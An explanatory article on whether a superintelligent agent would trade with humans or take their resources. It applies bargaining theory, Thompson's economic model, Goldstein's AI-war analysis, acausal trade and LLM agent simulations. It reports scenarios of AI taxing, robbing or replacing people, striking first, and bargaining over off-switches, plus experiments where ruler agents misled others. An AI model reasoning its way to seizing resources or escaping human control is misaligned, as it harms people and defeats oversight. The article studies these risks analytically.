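# Whether a superintelligent agent would trade with others or take what it wants

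## What do trading and taking mean for a superintelligent agent?

A superintelligent agent is a system that pursues goals and far exceeds humans at nearly every cognitive task. The ability part of this definition follows common usage. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025), for example, describes superintelligence as AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. A program that only answered questions, however well, would have no use for anybody's land or electricity, but an agent can use such resources to pursue its goals. When someone else holds the resources it needs, it can trade for them or take them.

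A goal here is just a ranking of the ways the world could turn out, whether or not any person would share it. The standard example is the paperclip maximiser, an agent that only wants as many paperclips as possible. The philosopher Nick Bostrom made it famous. *Some economics of artificial super intelligence* (Thompson, 2025) quotes his version, in which the AI converts first the Earth and then ever larger parts of the observable universe into paperclips. The example is deliberately silly, with paperclips standing in for any goal that doesn't include people. Because paperclips are easy to count, we can check whether a proposed bargain would leave the agent with more of them.

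### Trade, taking and compromise

In the economist Thompson's model, a paperclip maximiser needs zinc to make paperclips, and humans own the zinc. The AI can buy it at the market price, in exchange for cash, effort or computing power, or it can steal it.

Trade is an exchange in which each side gives something up because it expects to end up with more of what it wants. It does not require goodwill or equal strength, and the terms can heavily favor one side. Taking means acquiring resources without the holder's consent and without giving anything in return.

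Taking includes more than a single violent seizure. In one of Thompson's scenarios, an AI too strong to resist takes part of the zinc in every period and leaves people just enough to keep them producing. He calls this taxation and counts it as a kind of theft, since the humans get nothing in return. Zinc that people hand over under blackmail is also taken, because consent under a threat is not worth much. Thompson counts pollution as taking too, since an AI whose factories lower the value of what people own, and which doesn't compensate them, has in effect taken something from them. So an AI that lets people live may still be taking from them rather than trading with them.

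A compromise goes further than a swap of goods, because the agent gives up some of its own goal so that another agent gets part of what it wants. *The Hour I First Believed*, a blog essay about bargaining between superintelligences, gives a simple example. Humans build an AI that wants paperclips, aliens in the Andromeda galaxy build one that wants thumbtacks, and the two meet. Both can work out that the paperclip AI would have a 60 per cent chance of winning a war. Instead of fighting, they rewrite themselves as a single agent that pursues paperclips and thumbtacks in a 60–40 mix. Each accepts the mix because it expects a war to leave it worse off, not because it has come to value the other's product.

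### Why other agents' holdings become a target

Resources are useful for almost any goal. This is part of what AI safety researchers call the instrumental convergence thesis, which holds that agents with very different final goals are likely to adopt the same subgoals. These include acquiring resources and preserving and improving themselves, which help with nearly any goal. Thompson gives the example of an AI whose job is to clean a factory. The AI will do the job better if it can amass the supplies it needs.

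The thesis has a nastier consequence in the case of the paperclip maximiser, because people are themselves a resource. According to a list of such arguments on Econlib (2016), the maximiser does not hate anyone, but human bodies consist of atoms that could become paperclips, so it would forgo paperclips by leaving people alive.

The thesis gives an agent a reason to want zinc, but no reason to steal it if buying it is cheaper. Thompson suggests that economising, by which he means choosing the least costly means to an end, may be a subgoal that nearly every goal favours. Leaving people alive has an opportunity cost, but the maximiser would still do it if it gained more paperclips than it gave up by sparing them. Whether it would spare them therefore depends on whether there is any way for their survival to produce that gain.

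### Reasons for leaving others alone

An agent might let others keep what they have because it cares about them. It might also do so because it needs something from them, such as their labour, their knowledge, or merely that they not fight back, or because it expects a third party to reward its restraint.

Whether an agent trades or takes depends on whether it needs others' cooperation and whether a third party would reward it for restraint. An agent that cares about people would spare them without getting anything in return. Thompson rules this out by assuming a misaligned AI that gives human welfare zero weight. But training could conceivably leave an actual AI with some faint concern for people, enough to spend a billionth of its resources on them and no more. From the outside, that AI could look exactly like one that spared the Earth in the hope of a reward. Weak caring is therefore a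 rival explanation, and anyone who claims that bargaining would save humanity has to show that bargaining would have an effect beyond that of weak caring.

### Linear and saturating goals

How much others must offer an agent in exchange for its restraint depends on whether it values extra resources less as it gains more. An agent with a linear goal values each further unit of resources as much as the last, while one with a saturating goal values further units less and less, or not at all after some point. The paperclip maximiser has a linear goal by definition, since it values the trillionth paperclip as much as the first. An agent that wants only to calculate some mathematical constant to 400 decimal places has a saturating goal, because more resources are worth nothing to it once it has enough computers for the calculation.

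Suppose an agent controls 1,000 star systems, one of which has people in it. If it takes all 1,000 for itself, there is a 1 in 10,000 chance that someone stronger is watching and will take everything from it. If it spares the inhabited system, it is certain to keep the other 999.

An agent with a linear goal compares 999 star systems with an expected 0.9999 × 1,000 = 999.9. It takes the inhabited one.

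Suppose instead that the agent has a saturating goal, on a scale from 0 to 1, and that every further 100 star systems close half of the remaining distance to 1. The value of holding *x* star systems is then 1 − (1/2)^(*x*/100). The first hundred bring the agent to 0.5, the second hundred to 0.75, and all 1,000 to about 0.999. The last star system adds only about 0.000007. A 1 in 10,000 chance of losing everything lowers the agent's expected value by about 0.0001, roughly fifteen times as much, so it spares the people. It would spare them at any risk above about 1 in 147,000, whereas the linear agent would do so only at a risk above 1 in 1,000.

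Nobody knows what shape the goals of a real superintelligent agent would have, and a goal can look more modest than it is. An agent that wants to keep one small thing safe forever can always use another star system to make it slightly safer. Its goal still saturates, but giving up even the last star system would make that thing slightly less safe.

### One universe or many

The zinc model and the war over paperclips and thumbtacks are set in a single universe, where the only agents that matter are those that can physically affect one another. Much of the debate uses a larger setting, the ensemble, which is a set of possible or actual worlds that all matter to the agent's choice. Each world has a weight, which is how much it counts in the agent's calculation. If a paperclip maximiser gives a world a weight of 0.1, it multiplies the paperclips there by 0.1 before adding them to its total.

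Writers consider several kinds of ensemble, and the weights mean something different in each. One consists of regions of a very large universe that are too far apart for signals to pass between them. A natural weight for each type of region is its share of the whole. Another consists of the branches in the many-worlds reading of quantum mechanics, where every possible outcome of a quantum event happens in its own branch and the theory gives each branch a weight. *The Hour I First Believed* uses an even larger ensemble, in which every logically coherent mathematical universe exists and the simpler ones exist "more".

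*The Mad Scientist Decision Problem* gives an example involving a merely possible world, one that does not exist. Alice, a computer scientist, has two AIs ready to start. One is an aligned AI, which pursues what its human makers would want on reflection, and the other is a paperclip maximiser. They share every algorithm and differ only in their goals. Alice flips a coin to decide which to start. It comes up heads, so she starts the aligned AI. Years later that AI learns about the coin. The world in which Alice started the paperclip maximiser had a probability of one half but never happened. The question is whether the aligned AI has any reason to make a few paperclips for the sake of that world.

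Agents in separate worlds cannot exchange goods. At most, they could engage in acausal trade, which is cooperation between agents that cannot interact, each acting on a prediction of what the other does. *The Hour I First Believed* gives an example in which a superintelligence that wants paperclips spares a small civilisation in its own universe, and a superintelligence that wants to protect sentient beings turns an uninhabited star in another universe into paperclips. Each has worked out that the other would cooperate only if it cooperated too.

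### Rules for choosing

Whether that makes sense depends on what counts as choosing well, and philosophers disagree about this even for ordinary people. The best-known test is Newcomb's problem, in which a predictor has already filled a box or left it empty based on its forecast of the player's choice. A simpler case is enough to show how the main rules for choosing differ. Two copies of one program sit in sealed rooms, and each must decide whether to grab the other's property. Each gains by grabbing, no matter what the other does, but both do better if neither grabs than if both do.

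Causal decision theory is the rule of choosing the act with the best physical effects. Neither copy can physically affect what the other decides, so each one grabs if it follows this rule.

An agent following evidential decision theory chooses the act that would be the best news about how the world is. If it is dealing with a copy of itself, leaving the copy's property alone is good news, because the copy is almost certainly doing the same.

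Logical decision theory is a family of decision rules under which an agent chooses as if it were setting the output of its decision procedure wherever anyone runs or predicts that procedure. The copies in the two rooms run the same procedure, so each chooses for both, and both leave the property alone.

A rule may also be updateless, which means that an agent using it follows the policy that looked best before the agent learned which world it is in. In Alice's case, an updateless AI works out which policy for both AIs looked best before the coin landed, and still follows it afterward.

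The decision rule an agent needs in order to trade depends on which ensemble of worlds it is considering. A maximiser that wants paperclips anywhere already cares about distant regions and quantum branches, since the paperclips there are real. To trade with agents there, it also needs a rule that treats its own choice as bearing on what happens in those places, which causal decision theory does not. Trade with merely possible worlds also requires the agent to be updateless. Alice's AI knows that the coin came up heads, so without updatelessness it would ignore the world where the coin came up tails. Even a causal agent might have a reason to spare people if it suspects that its surroundings are a simulation and that whoever runs it will reward good behaviour, because sparing them may then have ordinary causal effects on its own prospects.

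### How the debate developed

The first proposal, which Rolf Nelson posted to the SL4 mailing list in 2007, relied on simulations. People would promise publicly that, if they ended up with a friendly AI, they would have it simulate the rogue AIs that might have arisen instead and reward those that spared humanity. A real rogue AI could then never be sure it was not in a simulation. In 2009 Wei Dai asked on the forum LessWrong whether sufficiently intelligent agents in all possible worlds should strike one global bargain. Vladimir Nesov answered that they should, and that an AI that had wiped out humanity might even restore it as its side of the deal. In 2022 Nate Soares denied that decision theory would save humanity this way, arguing that nobody would offer the AI enough paperclips to make sparing us worthwhile. Matolcsi (2024), in *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing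 your life*, replied that an AI has good reason to give up a planet if it cannot rule out that a surviving civilisation is simulating it. Thompson's 2025 model considers only a single universe, and in it the worst outcome occurs only if humans can neither punish nor escape the AI and the AI cares little about the future.

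## When does the stronger side gain more by trading than by taking?

Political scientists have studied a version of this choice for decades, with states in place of AIs. Their standard tool is the bargaining model of war, which James Fearon set out in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995). War destroys some of what the two sides want, so however a war ends, both would have done better to agree on that outcome beforehand. Fearon asked what keeps rational leaders from reaching such an agreement.

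### What each side can get without fighting

Suppose two sides want the same prize, such as a strip of territory or all the matter in a solar system, whose value we set to 1. If they fight, the stronger side wins all of it with probability *p* and otherwise gets nothing. Fighting also causes losses of c_S for the stronger side and c_W for the weaker side. Both losses are measured as fractions of the prize's value, so losing the same army counts for less when the prize is worth more.

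The stronger side expects *p* − c_S from a war, so it will accept any share at least that large. That leaves at most 1 − *p* + c_S for the weaker side, which expects 1 − *p* − c_W from fighting and will refuse anything less. If the weaker side's share falls between those two limits, both sides do better than they would in a war. The gap between the limits is c_S + c_W, the total cost of the war.

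If two sides are nearly equal, with *p* = 0.6 and both costs at 0.1, the stronger side expects 0.5 from fighting and the weaker side 0.3. In a deal, the weaker side therefore gets between 0.3 and 0.5 of the prize, depending on how they bargain. A side that can make a take-it-or-leave-it offer can limit the other to what it would expect from war and keep all the savings from avoiding one.

Now let *p* = 0.999 and c_S = 0.0001. The stronger side expects 0.9989 from fighting, so the weaker side gets at most 0.0011, or about one star system out of 1,000. The weaker side may well get nothing, because it would rather surrender everything than fight if the damage it would suffer in a war is worth more than 0.001 of the prize.

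An agent with a saturating goal is easier to bargain with because it dislikes gambling. It would gain less by going from half the prize to all of it than it would lose by going from half to nothing. Fearon notes that a dislike of gambling tends to widen the range of possible settlements. Suppose the earlier saturating agent, whose distance to full satisfaction halves with every 100 star systems, has the same 0.999 chance of winning all 1,000, and would lose 0.0001 of what winning them is worth to it by fighting. It would settle for about 891 systems, leaving up to 109 for the weaker side.

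A peaceful settlement can still be a case of taking, like the zinc handed over under blackmail. If the weaker side starts with half the prize, a stronger side that is 99.9 per cent sure of winning will demand nearly all of that half and get it without a fight. The weaker side can offer only not to fight back, which is worth very little to an opponent that a fight would barely hurt.

To keep more, the weaker side needs something the stronger side would lose by fighting. Suppose peaceful dealings are worth *g* to the stronger side, again as a fraction of the prize, and a war would end them. The most the weaker side can get then rises to 1 − *p* + c_S + *g*. In the lopsided case, a *g* of 0.01 raises this limit about tenfold, from 0.0011 to 0.0111, so the value of trade matters far more than the cost of war for an agent this strong.

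### Why rational sides sometimes fight anyway

If there is always a settlement that both sides prefer to war, wars should not happen. One reason they do is private information. Each side usually knows more about its own strength than its rival does, and has a motive to exaggerate that strength.

Suppose the weaker side has to make an offer and doesn't know how strong its rival is. It thinks there is a 60 per cent chance that *p*, the rival's chance of winning a war, is 0.6 and a 40 per cent chance that it is 0.8. Fighting costs each side 0.1. To be certain of peace, the weaker side must offer 0.7, which leaves it with 0.3. If it offers only 0.5, it keeps 0.5 when *p* is 0.6, but when *p* is 0.8 the rival fights, and the weaker side expects 0.2 − 0.1 = 0.1. That averages 0.34, so the lower offer is better for the weaker side even though it leads to war 40 per cent of the time. The stronger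 kind of rival can't prevent this just by announcing its strength, because the other kind would make the same announcement.

Some prizes, such as a throne, are hard to divide. Fearon accepted this as a possible cause of war but doubted that it explains many wars, because the side that gives way can receive money or some other concession, or the two sides can draw lots. He notes that Mafia dons have apparently used lotteries to share out construction contracts among families.

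Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, took the lottery idea further. A war over something indivisible is already a lottery, and both sides suffer losses by fighting it. Drawing lots at the same odds would give each side the same chance of winning without those losses. But the loser of the draw can refuse to hand over the prize and fight after all, so the obstacle to a settlement is that the sides can't be held to their promises, rather than that the prize can't be divided.

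Powell thinks broken promises explain much of what private information cannot explain about war. He cites a study by Fearon in which 70 of the 123 civil wars that started between 1945 and 1999 lasted at least five years. After a few years of fighting, each side normally has a good idea of the other's strength, so ignorance is a poor explanation for why such long wars continue.

Promises are most likely to fail when the side making them is growing stronger. Suppose two sides divide a prize worth 1 every year, for a very long time. A war would destroy a fifth of the prize and give the winner the rest for good. The rising side would win with probability 0.3 today and 0.6 from next year on. If the declining side fights now, it has a 0.7 chance of holding what is left, which is worth 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56 a year. If it waits, the rising side can expect 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48 a year from a war and will demand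 at least that, which leaves the declining side at most 0.52, less than it expects from fighting now.

The rising side would promise the declining side 0.56 or more to avoid a war today, but the declining side knows that the rising side will have no reason to keep that promise next year. Giving up all of this year's prize would not be enough either, because one good year cannot make up for many worse ones. So the declining side attacks, even though each side knows the other's strength exactly and both would be better off with a promise that held.

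Powell shows that very patient sides will fight when Δ(1 − *d*) is larger than *d*, where *d* is the fraction that war destroys and Δ is the rise in the growing side's chance of winning. In the example, *d* is 0.2, so any rise above 0.25 leads to war, but a rise from 0.3 to 0.5 would not have. In general, war comes when power shifts in a single period by more than the surplus that remains after each side has received what it could have got by fighting. War therefore depends on how fast one side gains on the other, and a slow rise can end at the same balance of power without ever making war worthwhile.

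Sometimes a concession shifts the balance of power. Powell's examples are the Golan Heights in 1967 and Czechoslovakia during the Munich crisis, where whichever side got the territory would also be in a better position to demand more.

### Would AI and humanity go to war?

The philosopher Simon Goldstein applied this theory to AI in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* (2025). He considers AI systems that have goals in conflict with ours, can reason strategically, and are about as powerful as people, so that together they could stand up to a state. He leaves out systems dramatically stronger than humans. As the gap in power grows, the stronger side's losses from a conflict shrink towards nothing, and we no longer need a theory of bargaining to explain why it would fight. The paper therefore covers the period before superintelligence, but a deal that lasts beyond that period would have to be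 made during it.

Goldstein expects both sides to misjudge their chances. No one can convert an AI's score on a multiple-choice test into its odds in a war, and there has never been a war of this kind to learn from. Biological weapons may not harm an AI. Some people may also refuse to believe that an AI could be more than a docile tool, so they would put their own chance of winning at 100% and see nothing to negotiate.

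His argument from shifting power is stronger, because it depends only on AIs continuing to improve quickly. More data and computing power make them more capable, new abilities can appear suddenly, and AIs can help build better AIs. Humanity is then the declining side in Powell's model, so it has a reason to attack while it can still win, and an AI that expects this has a reason to attack first.

By Powell's formula, if an AI's chance of winning a war were going to jump from 30 to 99.9 per cent, patient humans would do better to fight at once unless the war destroyed more than about 41 per cent of everything at stake. This assumes that they know the jump is coming and care only about the size of their share, so it is not a forecast. But it shows that an early treaty is worth little if it depends only on the AI's later self-interest. If an AI promised people half the solar system when its chance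 of winning was 30 per cent, keeping that promise once its chance reached 99.9 per cent would mean giving away almost all of that half for nothing.

Whether an AI may improve itself and whether people may keep an off-switch are two of the most obvious things to bargain over, and both directly change the balance of power. Any compromise that allows a little self-improvement makes the AI somewhat stronger in the next negotiation, while accepting an off-switch makes it weaker in every later one.

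Goldstein's last worry is about wars that escalate. Human enemies often limit a war by stopping at lines that both recognise, such as a river or the distinction between soldiers and civilians. He models the choice as a game in which each side picks limited or total war. If both choose limited war, each gets 0.4, and if both choose total war, each gets 0.1. If only one chooses total war, it gets 0.3 and the other gets nothing. With these payoffs, a side should choose limited war only if it thinks the other is more than 50 per cent likely to do the same. Goldstein doubts that AIs and humans would have that confidence, because AIs may have no civilians, cities or territory for humans to spare in return for AIs sparing ours.

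The claim that AIs would have little to lose is less convincing. They run in data centres, which need power stations and chip factories, and these are large, fixed and easy to bomb. Goldstein discusses a published "price list" that matches each human city with a computing cluster, which would only work if AIs had something comparable to lose. He also suggests capping the growth of AI capabilities, measuring them better, and giving AIs a territory of their own, perhaps in Antarctica.

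### Merging instead of fighting

Agents that can rewrite their own goals may be able to solve the commitment problem in a way that states cannot. In Scott Alexander's *The Hour I First Believed*, for example, a paperclip AI and a thumbtack AI merge into one agent with their goals weighted 60–40. Once they have merged, neither original agent is left to break the agreement, and it no longer matters which of them would have grown faster.

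Alexander gives several reasons why two superintelligences, one that wants paperclips and one that wants thumbtacks, would prefer a bargain to war. Each might lose, and both would have to use resources on weapons that could have gone to paperclips or thumbtacks. The winner might be left so weak that a third party could defeat it. The loser might also destroy the universe before it is defeated. And if both can predict who would win, they have little reason to fight.

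Two AIs, one that wants paperclips and one that wants thumbtacks, could divide the universe between them, but merging can give both of them more. Suppose 100 star systems can each make 10 paperclips or 4 thumbtacks, and another 100 can each make 4 paperclips or 10 thumbtacks. If the paperclip AI gets 60 systems of each kind, it makes 840 paperclips, and the thumbtack AI makes 560 thumbtacks with the other 80. They could expect the same amounts from a war, before subtracting what the war used up or destroyed. A merged agent would use each system for what it makes best, and produce 1,000 of each. Two separate AIs could get the same result by trading systems, but a merged agent doesn't need to negotiate over each one, and it deals with outsiders as a single agent.

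If the successor's new goal counted a paperclip as 0.6 and a thumbtack as 0.4, it would make the right choice in this example. But if every system could make 10 of either, it would make only paperclips, and the thumbtack AI would have given up its existence without getting any thumbtacks in return. To avoid this, the two AIs would have to write the division into the successor's goal or draw lots at 60–40 odds.

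Alexander assumes that the two superintelligences trust each other. Each would have to check that the other had really rewritten itself and hadn't hidden a copy of its old self. This seems feasible, though far from guaranteed, for programs that can inspect each other's code, but people can't be inspected that way. Even if a weak party could take part in a merger, it would gain little, because at odds of 999 to 1 its goal would get a thousandth of the weight.

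### Comparative advantage

A very weak party's hope therefore rests mostly on *g*, the value to the stronger side of continuing to deal with it. Goldstein similarly suggests giving AIs property and contract rights so that they trade more with humans and would lose more by a war. David Ricardo's economic principle of comparative advantage seems to imply that there will always be something to trade, even with an agent that is better than people at everything.

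Suppose an agent can produce 1,000 units of computing or 100 units of food in an hour, while a person can produce 1 unit of computing or 2 of food. The agent is far better at both, but it gives up 10 units of computing for every unit of food it makes, while the person gives up only half a unit. Both gain if the person makes the food and trades it to the agent for between 0.5 and 10 units of computing per unit of food.

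Suppose one unit of food trades for 5 units of computing. Without trade, a person who needs one unit of food spends half an hour making it and the other half hour making half a unit of computing. With trade, the person spends the whole hour making food, eats one unit and sells the other to the agent for 5 units of computing, ending up 4.5 units better off. The agent gains 5 units, because making that food itself would have meant giving up 10 units of computing.

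Ricardo's principle holds however capable the agent is, provided that the agent would give up more computing than the person would to make the same amount of food. This is a reason to expect trade between an AI and people it cannot rob. But the principle only compares trading with leaving each other alone, and an agent that can take will also compare trading with taking.

The person's two units of food save the agent at most 20 units of computing an hour, and only if the agent gets them for free. Suppose that the land the person lives on and the power they use would yield 50 units an hour under the agent's machines. Taking the land and power would then gain the agent 30 units an hour more than even the best possible trade, so taking is better unless the agent loses more than that in the process. If the person needs one of the two units of food to stay alive, they have only one to sell, and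 trade saves the agent at most 10 units an hour.

Trading also becomes less attractive relative to taking as the agent improves. Suppose the agent becomes ten times as productive at everything, and can make 10,000 units of computing or 1,000 of food in an hour. It still gives up 10 units of computing for each unit of food it makes, so the person's food is worth no more to it than before. But if its machines also become ten times better at using land and power, the gain from getting rid of people and using their share rises from 50 to 500, while what people can offer stays at 20.

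Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers on the dangers of superintelligence, and Nate Soares both reject the idea that Ricardo's principle of comparative advantage is reassuring, for much the same reasons. Yudkowsky has pointed out that the principle did not keep horses out of the glue factory once there were cars. A horse could still pull a cart, and in the narrow sense it still had a comparative advantage in doing so, but its work was no longer worth the feed and land it needed.

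The objection depends on the numbers, which may favour trade for a while. An AI that has just escaped human control has few machines of its own, so it can't yet get 50 units from anyone's land, and it depends on power stations that people run. People might therefore be worth a good deal to it, but only until it can build replacements, and an AI that can foresee this has a strong reason to build them.

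### Why don't we trade with ants?

People who expect a superintelligence to ignore human offers often say that we don't trade with ants. In 2023 the AI researcher Katja Grace argued that the comparison supports the opposite conclusion. Ants could do a lot for us. They could clean places we can't reach, or check them for damage, in return for some sugar. Even a deal in which they left the kitchen and we didn't poison them would be worth having. According to Grace, we don't make such deals because we can't explain them to ants, whereas an AI could explain its terms to us.

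If she is right, the analogy is much less gloomy than it sounds. We would be in the ants' position only if there were many jobs that we did better than the AI and that it would happily pay us to do, but it couldn't tell us so.

One reply is that ants lack more than language. Even if an ant colony could agree to leave the kitchen, it would soon return, because ants can't plan or keep to an agreement. An AI might find people similarly unable to do what its more complicated deals required. Grace answers that useful deals can be very simple, and that people could easily manage one like "stay over there and we will leave you alone."

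A stronger objection is that communication, which allows trade, also makes it easier to take people's labour as well as their belongings. Dogs understand rewards, and so to some extent do horses and chimpanzees, but we mostly own these animals rather than trade with them. We decide where they live and whether they breed, and we use rewards to control them. Beekeepers take the honey and leave the bees cheaper syrup. Human slaves could talk as well as their owners could, but this made it easier to put them to work and did not lead their owners to pay them.

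The objection closest to Yudkowsky's is that humans use ants for so little because we can't build a better ant. If we could make a tiny robot that cleaned pipes and never ate the sugar, we would use that instead, even if the ants spoke English. A superintelligent agent could presumably build a machine to do nearly any job a person can. It would also have less to fear from its machines than from people. If even one person in a hundred tried to sabotage the work, the agent could lose more by guarding against sabotage than it gained from all the workers.

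Ants could also ask for payment to go away. If an exterminator costs $20,000 and the ants offer to leave for $1,000, the bargaining model implies that the householder should pay. Critics of Grace's argument doubt that anyone would, because it looks like extortion and paying would encourage other colonies to try it. The same doubt applies to weak parties in general, since the range of settlements in Fearon's model only helps a weak party if the strong one is willing to reward it for being hard to remove.

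### Experiments with language-model agents

Researchers have put language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, into small simulated worlds where they can work, trade or rob. In an early and well-known example, *Artificial Leviathan* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2024) gave nine agents, all running on OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo, 10 units of land and 2 of food each. Each day, every agent ate one unit of food and could farm, offer a trade, try to rob another agent or give something away. The victim of a robbery could resist, with odds that depended on the two agents' relative strength, or submit permanently to the robber in exchange for protection.

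Robbery was widespread among the agents at first, and no agent ever gave anything away. In all four baseline runs, every agent ended up under a single ruler, as the philosopher Thomas Hobbes thought people without a government would.

The rules account for much of this pattern, so it is limited evidence that AIs take first and make peace later. Submission was permanent and an agent that submitted brought its own subordinates along, so chains of command could grow but could hardly shrink. Subordinates also had to let their superior rob them. Hunger is a poor explanation for the robbery, because farming 10 units of land produced an average of 5 units of food a day, five times what an agent ate. The prompts had assigned each agent a level of aggressiveness and of greed, and had told it to care about status.

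The agents in the simulation were also closely matched. An agent one standard deviation above average in strength would have beaten one a standard deviation below average only about 60 per cent of the time. We can't learn much from those odds about an agent that wins 999 times in 1,000.

In *The Yerkes-Dodson Curve for AI Agents*, Pasichnyk (2026) gave the agents no such personalities and no advice on strategy. Sixteen agents running on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from the AI company Anthropic, moved around a nine-by-nine grid where they could gather food, trade or attack one another. Each turn used up some of an agent's food, and an agent that ran out died. Pasichnyk varied how much food each turn used up and kept the food supply the same. The main series had six runs of at most 60 turns each.

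| Food cost per turn | Completed trades | Attacks | Survivors out of 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 (first run) | 11 | 76 | 3 |
| 2 (second run) | 12 | 85 | 4 |
| 4 | 12 | 63 | 2 |
| 5 | 29 | 61 | 2 |
| 6 | 16 | 39 | 1 |
| 7 | 8 | 19 | 1 |

Pasichnyk's main claim is that trade peaks when survival is moderately hard. The peak comes from a single run with 29 trades, and only the easiest setting was run twice, so it may be chance. The more robust pattern is that attacks outnumbered trades in every run, by about seven to one when food was easiest to get and about two to one at the peak. But an attack in this game injures the victim and uses up one of the attacker's tokens, and the listed rules give the attacker no loot, so the agents were removing competitors rather than taking their food.

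In a separate run, agents could reproduce, and survival was as easy as in the mildest setting of the main series. The agents made 6 trades and no attacks, and 12 were alive at the end. This was one run on a smaller grid with different rules, so it can't show that reproduction made the difference, but it shows how much the same model's behaviour changes with the game. Behaviour also varies between models. Pasichnyk cites earlier work in which GPT-4o and Gemini agents had attack rates above 80 per cent when resources were scarce.

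None of these simulations gives one agent a large advantage. *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (2026) comes closer, although its agents draw on a shared resource and do not rob each other. It compares a game among equals with three versions in which one agent has increasing power over the others. Across six models, the survival rate fell by 34.5 per cent with the mildest inequality, by 72.7 per cent under a more powerful ruler, and by 87.3 per cent when the ruler could also misrepresent the facts to the others. The ruler's rate of extraction was 13.5 percentage points higher with this ability than without it.

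The reasons the agents gave also changed in at least some models. Human annotators judged GPT-4o's reasoning to be considerate of others in 87 or 88 per cent of cases when it was a subordinate, but in 50 per cent when it was a ruler able to mislead the rest. The 50 per cent figure is a rough estimate, because there were only ten samples for each model in each role and version.

Greater power was associated with more taking here, but the taking was self-defeating, because the agents used up the resource they were supposed to share and efficiency fell by as much as 61.4 per cent. A superintelligent agent would presumably not make that mistake with something it needed. It would leave enough of the resource for it to recover, and enough for the people who tended it to live on, but only until the agent had a better way to get what they produced.

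## What could restrain an agent much stronger than those it deals with?

Economists have long studied how weak parties fare under strong ones, such as autocrats and bandits, and Thompson applies their ideas to an AI that wants people's zinc. He assumes for the sake of argument that the AI is misaligned, acquisitive and stronger than people. He starts with a world where a government can still punish the AI, then removes people's protections one at a time, asking at each step whether the AI would take everything.

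### When people can punish theft

The AI moves first and either buys the zinc or steals it. If it steals, people can either do nothing or take the zinc back and punish the AI, for example by fining it, capping its electricity or cutting off its internet access. The AI most prefers unpunished theft, then buying, then punished theft.

Whether the AI steals depends on whether people would really punish it. They lose *H* if they let a theft go and *C* if they punish it, so they punish only if *C* is smaller than *H*. Suppose the stolen zinc is worth 10 to them. If they would lose 4 by punishing the AI, they would punish it, and the AI, expecting this, buys the zinc. If they could punish it only by shutting down a power grid they also depend on, and would lose 30 by doing so, they would let the theft go, and the AI steals.

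Thompson concludes that it would be sensible for people to tolerate some theft, as societies tolerate some crime because stopping all of it would cost too much. An AI could exploit this by committing small thefts, each worth less than the cost of punishing it, unless people were willing to punish them at a loss.

### When people can leave

Now suppose that no government can punish the AI, but other AIs nearby are just as strong. Each can rob the people in its own area but not those in a rival's. If the local AI takes everything, people can move some of their zinc production to a rival that takes less. The local AI can prevent this by skimming, which means taking little enough that people prefer to stay. Thompson compares this to the economist Charles Tiebout's 1956 account of residents choosing between local governments by moving.

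The AI now has to weigh zinc today against zinc later. Its discount factor, δ, measures its patience and lies between 0 and 1. Zinc in the next period is worth δ times as much to it as zinc now, so one unit in every period, starting now, is worth 1/(1 − δ).

Suppose stealing everything yields 1 in this period but only 0.2 in each later one, because people have left. Skimming yields 0.6 in every period. Compared with skimming, stealing gains the AI 0.4 now and loses it 0.4 in every later period, so the AI skims if its discount factor δ is at least 0.5. In general, if stealing yields *S* at first and *s* in each later period, and skimming always yields *T*, the AI skims when δ(*S* − *s*) is at least *S* − *T*.

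People still get nothing for their zinc. Thompson assumes that an AI gains more by stealing what little it can after people have fled than by buying zinc at the market price, so it never buys. His argument also requires the rival to be gentler, perhaps because it wants less zinc or is more benevolent. If the rivals colluded, or merged into one agent like the paperclip and thumbtack AIs, people would have nowhere to flee.

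### When the ruler expects to stay

An AI that people can neither punish nor escape has, in effect, a claim on everything they will ever produce. If it takes all their zinc today, they have little reason to make more tomorrow, so it taxes them instead of robbing them. Thompson takes this idea from the economist Mancur Olson, who argued in 1993 that a secure autocrat has an "encompassing interest" in his subjects' output and so limits what he takes for selfish reasons.

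Suppose people produce 1 unit of zinc per period. If the AI takes it all and they never produce again, it gets 1. If it takes half every period forever, it gets 0.5/(1 − δ), where δ is its discount factor. This is more than 1 when δ exceeds 0.5, and it is 10 when δ is 0.95. If people kept working a little after the robbery, so that the AI could still take 0.2 in each later period, it would prefer taking half only if δ exceeded 0.625.

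Thompson expects a superintelligence to be very patient because it has no natural lifespan and can back itself up, so most of its existence lies ahead of it. But patience also depends on security. If a rival has a 60 per cent chance of overthrowing the AI in every period, the AI would take everything now, because it can't value the next period's zinc at more than 0.4 of today's, however long it could live in principle.

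The June 2026 version of the paper applies this argument to AI safety. Some researchers have proposed building AIs that care only about the near future, since these would have less reason to seek power or resist being shut down. Thompson warns that this could backfire, because a short-sighted AI that became powerful anyway would be the kind that plunders.

A patient AI might even limit how much it takes. If people produce 1 unit when the AI takes half, but 1.4 units when they trust it never to take more than 40 per cent, the limit raises its income from 0.5 to 0.56 units. No one could enforce this limit, which is the problem Powell found with promises between states. The AI would keep to it only because people would produce less if it didn't.

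Thompson accepts that the ruler might still enslave people, but expects it to leave them enough to stay productive, for the same reason it would leave taxpayers enough.

### Replacing people with machines

In Thompson's model, the AI can buy from people, tax them or rob them, but it can't replace them with machines. If it could, its patience would endanger people instead of protecting them.

Suppose people on a piece of land produce 1 per period and an AI takes half of it in tax. Machines on the same land would yield *r* per period, all of which would go to the AI. If replacing the people costs nothing, the AI does so once *r* exceeds 0.5, even if the machines produce less than the people did.

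Replacement would presumably cost something. Say it costs 1, which the AI can cover by seizing everything people have just produced, and the machines start work in the next period. Replacement is then worth δ*r*/(1 − δ), against 0.5/(1 − δ) for taxation, so it is better when δ is greater than 0.5/*r*. What the AI does depends on its patience and on how good the machines are:

| Machines' yield per period (*r*) | Robs people once | Taxes people | Replaces people |
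|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | δ below 0.5 | δ from 0.5 to 0.83 | δ above 0.83 |
| 0.8 | δ below 0.5 | δ from 0.5 to 0.63 | δ above 0.63 |
| 1 | δ below 0.5 | never | δ above 0.5 |
| 2 | δ below 0.33 | never | δ above 0.33 |

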